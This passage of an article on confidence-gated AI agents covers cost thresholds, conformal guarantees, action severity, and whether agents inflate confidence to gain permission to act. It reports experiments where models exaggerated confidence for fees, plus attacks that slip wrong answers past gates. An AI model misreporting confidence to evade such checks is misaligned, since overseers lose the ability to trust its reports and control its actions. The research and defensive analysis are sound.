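| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask for help with most cases even if the hint were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompt didn't mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt could find that its agent had mostly stopped asking for help. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. Each threshold is a rough summary, since some models asked for help more often at a higher accuracy than at a lower one.

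The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help when the hint was removed. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini seems well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

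They then told two models that the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for asking for help, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting alone. The next table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
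| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Fine-tuning it on worked examples helped far more. Each example took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in the training examples.

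Without the hint, the trained model was right only about 84% of the time, because it made up an accuracy and used that in the arithmetic. So the training taught it to apply the cost rule to a probability it is given. An agent in use would have to estimate the probability itself, and fine-tuning on this calculation doesn't improve that estimate.

### Selective prediction and guarantees

A gate is a form of selective prediction, which researchers have studied since long before language models. People choose the threshold from a limited record, so it can fit chance patterns in that record. Alves and Vermeersch set one text classifier's threshold for 97% accuracy on accepted answers, but accuracy was 94.2% on held-out answers that met the threshold, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

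The remedy is to fix the threshold first and then test it on new cases, but a strict target requires many of them. If the company checks the orders that pass its gate and finds no errors, it needs 59 such orders to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the orders the gate passes are correct, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At 11% coverage, getting 59 takes about 560 incoming orders. A 99% target requires 299 error-free orders, which takes more than 33,000 incoming orders at 0.9% coverage.

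Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. With 99 past cases, for example, the method gives each case a score for how badly the right answer fitted the model's output, such as that answer's rank among the model's candidates. It sorts these scores from best to worst. For a new case, it keeps every candidate that scores no worse than the 95th. If the new case is like the old ones, the right answer's score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the order, so the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

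The agent would act alone when the set holds one candidate and ask for help when it holds several. But the 95% guarantee doesn't apply specifically to the actions it takes alone. Suppose that 5 of 100 sets leave out the correct action, and that all five are among the 50 sets with a single candidate. The agent is then wrong in 10% of the cases where it acts alone, even though the guarantee holds.

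*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses the method to give a whole system a single "reliability level". The system answers each question about ten times, and a person checks the most common answer for 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of right answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number of questions checked. It is 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on exam questions.

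A company can decide from this number whether to use a system at all but, as with Agent A's constant report, not which answers to check. The paper says the number is within 1/(n + 1) of the true level, but that bound is for the average over many possible batches of questions. For a system that is right 95% of the time, one batch of 50 has a standard error of about three percentage points.

All of this depends on new cases resembling old ones. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. This condition fails when a coding agent moves to a harder project, and it also fails for the steps within one attempt. Lin and colleagues add that guarantees for separate steps, like calibration, don't carry over to the whole task.

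Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies groups of models that see each other's answers before giving their own. An attacker who controls some of the answers can pull the other models towards a wrong one, which changes their scores. The paper tested a conformal gate calibrated on discussions without an attacker. Among questions where the attack changed the answer, the gate let the attacker's answer through 12% of the time when it pooled several models' predictions, and 71% of the time with Qwen2.5-32B alone.

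### What a probability leaves out

So far every wrong order has cost the same. But an agent with broad permissions can make mistakes that differ enormously in severity, and a 99% chance of success doesn't indicate whether a failure would mean a misnamed file or a deleted customer database.

Some designs still let an agent act only when its confidence passes a threshold. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for all three of its specialised agents and for every task. Confidence is a weighted average of the agent's stated confidence and its past success rate on that kind of task. When confidence is below 0.5, the task goes to another agent or to a vote, never to a person. Accuracy on 700 test tasks was 82.4%, compared with 65.3% for a single agent. A uniform threshold makes sense for a test where each wrong answer loses one point. It would be reckless for an agent that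 can both draft and send emails, because sending a wrong email can do more harm than drafting one.

Many other writers want the action to determine how much freedom the agent has. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat a task's uncertainty, the severity of failure and the reversibility of the task's effects as separate properties. They argue for tighter control when delegating a financial trade or the deletion of a database than when delegating a draft. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) also considers whether an action affects other people and whether it gives anyone new access. For banks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out twelve classes of action, from reading a record to creating further agents,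 and specifies which an agent may take.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments. In one case study, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical it is for a person to check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It is allowed to diagnose another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to fix them. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes, regardless of its confidence.

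In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) go further in separating an agent's freedom from its ability. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and switch it off. They argue that the level is a design decision, so designers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user at every turn. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. A change of tools or setting could require a new certificate. On this view, better confidence reports wouldn't by themselves entitle an agent to more freedom.

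### Trouble with grading actions

People disagree about how reversible an action is. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale. Reading data is at the bottom, and sending information to outsiders is at the top because recipients can remember a message after it is deleted. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original grades, and 67 were higher than the originals. Some of the differences came from unclear rules, such as whether notifying someone else counts as disclosure.

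A grade can also be wrong in particular circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a file undoes an agent's edit but also erases anything a colleague has added since. In Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, the standard way to undo a commit didn't fully restore the earlier state if a merge was in progress. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

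Approval rules also wear people out. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs under their rules, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who see too many requests approve them by reflex, and IMDA suggests treating a very low rejection rate as a possible sign of this. A rule based only on the type of action makes this worse because it sends the reviewer every payment, including the many that are obviously fine.

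### Using both

The cost rule already combines the two views, since it compares the agent's confidence with a threshold that depends on W. It also suggests that confidence matters mainly when a mistake would be moderately costly. If a mistake costs little more than a check, the threshold is so low that the agent can act alone whatever confidence it reports. If a mistake costs $1 million and a check costs $5, the threshold is 99.9995%. The company would need to see about 600,000 actions pass a gate without one failure to be 95% confident that the gate was that accurate. For such actions, the advocates of limits by severity are right that a fixed requirement for approval is the only sensible rule.

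Confidence can decide which payments a person reviews. READY, a test procedure from Scale AI, takes this approach. It searches for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that policy on new cases (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *READY or Not*). Users can also limit losses from severe failures, for example by capping the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. A policy with good average accuracy would then fail if its rare mistakes were disastrous.

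Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 agents and 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and the policy either accepted the verdict or sent it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Qualifying at a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

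Both shares seem high for a target so close to the agents' own accuracy. If a clinician corrected every error in a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits, its accuracy would rise to about 83%. Imperfect reviewers or the margin needed to pass the statistical test could explain why the shares are so high. Either way, two agents with similar leaderboard scores can need very different amounts of supervision.

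It may be easier to lower W than to raise the AUROC. Suppose the company arranges free returns, so a wrong order costs $20 instead of $500. The threshold falls from 99% to 75%. With an AUROC of 0.85 and a 50% success rate, coverage rises from 0.4% to 28%, even though the agent's confidence reports are no better than before. But returns help only with mistakes that somebody notices. If half of the wrong orders go unnoticed and still cost $500 each, the average mistake costs $260, and the threshold rises back to 98%.

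## Would the reports stay honest if the agent's freedom to act depended on them?

In most studies of agent confidence, the agent gains nothing by reporting a high number. A gate changes this because it lets the agent act only when its reported confidence is high enough. If training rewards the agent for acting, or for finishing tasks that require acting, an AUROC measured before the gate was added may no longer hold.

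### What a threshold does to the best report

Suppose training uses the Brier penalty, (c − Y)², for a report c and an outcome Y of 1 or 0. With this penalty alone, the agent does best to report its true chance of success, p. Now suppose the agent also gains 0.04 whenever the gate lets it act, and the gate requires a report of 90%. Reporting 0.9 instead of p adds (0.9 − p)² to the average penalty, so it pays whenever

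(0.9 − p)² < 0.04

which is true for every p between 0.7 and 0.9.

| True chance of success | Extra penalty for reporting 90% | Gain from acting | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 90% |
| 85% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 90% |
| 95% | not needed | 0.04 | 95% |

Every action with a chance of success between 70% and 90% now gets the same report of 90%. If the chances are spread evenly over that range, honest reports would have a Type 2 AUROC of 0.60 within it, while the identical reports have 0.5. Rescaling can correct the reported 90% to the group's average of 80%, but it can't separate actions with a 72% chance from those with an 88% chance.

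*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, an agent does best by exaggerating whenever its gain from acting exceeds the squared distance to the threshold, weighted by how heavily training penalises inaccuracy. The paper also considers raising the threshold to compensate. To let through only actions with at least a 90% chance, the gate in the example would have to require 0.9 + √0.04, or 110%, which no report can reach. Raising the threshold works here only if the gain is at most (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01.

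Strict gates are the most vulnerable to inflated reports. The ordering agent needed a 99% chance of success on each order, and at that threshold the gain can be at most 0.0001. If the gain were 0.04, the agent would do best to report 99% for any order with more than a 79% chance of success. An order with a 79% chance costs the company $105 on average if nobody checks it, while a check costs $5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) may not reveal the problem. Lovén and colleagues point out that if an agent always reports its average success rate, as Agent A does, and that average is above the threshold, every action would pass the gate and the agent would have no calibration error.

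### Scoring rules when forecasts affect decisions

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which an adviser forecasts how each of several options would turn out and the decision-maker always picks the one with the best forecast. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee that the decision-maker identifies and takes her preferred option. Nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out, so the adviser can steer her choice with false forecasts about them that no one can score.

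Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a decision-maker can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if she chooses at random, with some chance of picking each one. She will therefore sometimes take an option she believes is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the randomness by scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whichever option she takes. For example, a coding agent could predict whether its patch will pass a hidden set of tests, if the tests run on every patch, merged or not.

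Another problem is that scoring an adviser's reports can bias its recommendations if it also recommends the action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a Brier score for the recommended action favours actions whose results are easy to predict. The adviser can guarantee a perfect score by recommending a fix that is certain to fail and reporting a 0% chance of success, but not by recommending one that works half the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the adviser a share in the decision-maker's success, so that it has a reason to recommend the best action and report that action's expected value honestly. For a task that succeeds or fails, the expected value is the probability of success.

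The RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues used to train stated confidence turns out to have this form. It adds 1 for a right answer to the usual Brier reward, and since Y² = Y,

1 − (c − Y)² + Y = 1 + 2cY − c²

A report of confidence c earns 2c − c² if the action succeeds and loses c² if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals p, the probability of success. But this reward doesn't remove the agent's separate gain from getting permission to act.

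*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who stand to gain from the decision their forecasts inform, such as a company division that misreports demand for its products to influence research spending. The paper develops scoring rules that compensate experts for this interest. In the agent example above, the designer would also give the agent 0.04 when the gate stops it, so that it gains nothing extra from being allowed to act. The designer has to know the size of the gain, which may differ between tasks.

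A report can also change the outcome it predicts. If an agent reports 60% confidence in a patch, and that report sends the patch to a reviewer who fixes it, the patch succeeds and the 60% looks too low. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that when reports influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from the forecaster's beliefs. It also shows that some scoring rules can keep this difference small if there are only two possible outcomes and the report's influence is limited.

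### What models do when a report earns a fee

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. It put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a two-round game in which the model earned a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and the model chose which of the two to report. When its true chance was 15%, it reported 85% on 56% of tasks. If half of all tasks had a 15% chance of success, the model would succeed on only about 60% of the tasks for which it reported 85%.

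The model had the correct number, so these reports weren't mistakes about its ability. However, the prompt told it to maximise its fees, called it "strategic" and said that its signal need not match the truth. The result is evidence that a model can exaggerate for gain when its instructions encourage it to, but much weaker evidence that it would do so without such instructions. The rate also depended on the wording, rising to 86% with one alternative prompt.

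Arghal and colleagues then gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it how likely it was to succeed. The model answered each question twice, once in an ordinary prompt and once in the first round of the game. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
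| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy at 90% confidence or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Someone who used the ordinary test to set a 90% confidence threshold would expect 87% of the answers that passed to be right, but in the game only 74% would be. Overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but almost two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain. The gap in reported confidence between right and wrong answers also shrank, which is better evidence that the reports became less informative. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%. Running the same game with an instruction to report honestly would help separate the effect of the incentive from that of a long and unusual prompt.

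Arghal and colleagues also calculate how much the exaggeration in the first experiment would harm a user. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the benefit of having an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss, because the exaggeration removes information from the reports. About two thirds of the loss occurs in the second round, where the researchers did not measure the model's behaviour, so these figures depend heavily on an assumption about that round.

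### Exaggeration without any intent

An agent's confidence reports can become inflated even if the agent isn't hiding a lower internal estimate. If high reports earned more reward during training, the agent will produce more of them.

Lovén and colleagues imitated this with selection instead of training. Three small open models produced up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks, and a program picked one answer per task using a Brier score plus a bonus for clearing a confidence threshold. Confidence was the average token probability, so the models did not choose what to report. With the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the largest bonus, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41% worse than with no bonus. When the threshold was 70%, about 66% of the selected reports on tasks where the model's real success rate was below the threshold fell between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the program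 picked at random.

The program applied the formula directly, so it was almost bound to produce this pattern. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same exaggeration. A developer would most want evidence from training an agent whose permissions depended on its reports, and none of these experiments did that.

One way to look for deliberate misreporting is to ask for the confidence again when nothing depends on it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does this by showing a model its own answer in a fresh conversation, without the instruction that produced it. A lower number suggests that the original setting raised the report. It doesn't prove intent, because confidence also shifts between contexts for no strategic reason. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the same partial reasoning lower confidence on average in the baseline context than in others, although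 they had nothing to gain. This comparison also wouldn't detect a bias that training has built into every report, which would show up only in a record of outcomes.

### Pressure from the prompt

People can also change a model's stated confidence through the prompt, without offering the model anything. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that manipulated prompts could seriously distort stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a prompt's tone alone can raise confidence without making it more informative. Asking a model to base its report on its internal probabilities didn't by itself make the report match them. Persuasion can lower confidence. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually gave in started with an average confidence of 4.2 out of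 5, which fell in each round until they changed their answer.

Some changes to the prompt make little difference. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reworded the confidence question and used a percentage scale. Four of the five models shifted by less than 0.10, and all five remained overconfident. Telling a model what depends on its decision can help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found this when they stated the consequences of mistakes and let models reason about them, but their models had nothing to gain from acting alone.

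### Hiding the threshold

The simplest remedy is to reward the report only for accuracy. Most training complicates this because it rewards finished tasks, and an agent that the gate stops doesn't finish. The developer would have to give the same credit for a task that the agent hands to a person as for one it finishes.

Hiding the threshold doesn't remove the incentive, but it can make the damage repairable. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Each extra percentage point in the report then adds 2 points to the chance of permission. With the gain of 0.04, the agent's expected reward, apart from terms it can't change, is

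−(c − p)² + 0.04 × 2(c − 0.5)

This is highest at c = p + 0.04, so over most of the range every report is four percentage points too high. The reports stay in the right order, and rescaling can correct the error. This works only if the threshold varies during training, because the agent could learn a fixed threshold from which reports were followed by permission. Varying the threshold also lets through some risky actions, so the training is safer in a simulated environment.

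### A separate estimator

A separate model could estimate the agent's confidence and be rewarded for accuracy, but not for whether the action is allowed. Lovén and colleagues prove that honest reports are then the estimator's best choice, provided it knows as much about the agent's chances of success as the agent does. Small errors still affect which actions are allowed. If the estimator is typically off by five percentage points, its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0025, but it will allow many actions that fall just below the required standard.

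The bigger difficulty is that an estimator often has less information than the agent. The fresh reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, for example, could barely tell good patches from bad ones. If training still rewards the agent for getting permission, the agent may learn to produce work that the estimator scores highly even when it is bad, so someone has to compare the estimator's scores with outcomes too.

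### Random audits and loss of authority

The developer can check a random sample of the patches that passed the gate. If the agent reports 90%, she needs to check about 130 patches to distinguish a true success rate of 90% from 80%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 470. She should also look separately at reports just above the threshold, because the overall rate can hide a weaker group. If half the passed patches have a 100% chance of being right and half have an 80% chance, the overall rate is still 90%.

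A cluster of reports just above the threshold is a warning sign that is easier to check for, but models often report numbers such as 90 and 95 even without a threshold, so she would need to compare the reports with those from before the gate was added.

Audits can also correct the incentive if training uses their results. In the example, suppose auditors check 10% of the actions that pass and each failure they find costs the agent 4. A failed action then costs it 0.4 on average, and its expected gain from acting is

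0.04 − 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4(p − 0.9)

This is positive only when p is above 90%, so the agent no longer gains by exaggerating to get past the gate. The agent now has a share in the result, as Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend, and its ratio of gain to loss is the same one that makes 90% the right threshold for the user. The correction fails for mistakes that auditors can't recognise.

Finally, the developer can withdraw the agent's authority when its audited success rate falls. In Arghal and colleagues' game, the prospect of losing future work modestly deterred exaggeration. When one failure could end the user's trust, the model exaggerated on about 56% of hard tasks if future fees mattered more than the current one, and on 69% if the current fee mattered more. A deployed model that doesn't learn from its record may not respond to the threat at all, but withdrawal still limits the damage, whether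 the cause is deliberate misreporting, a trained bias or a harder project.
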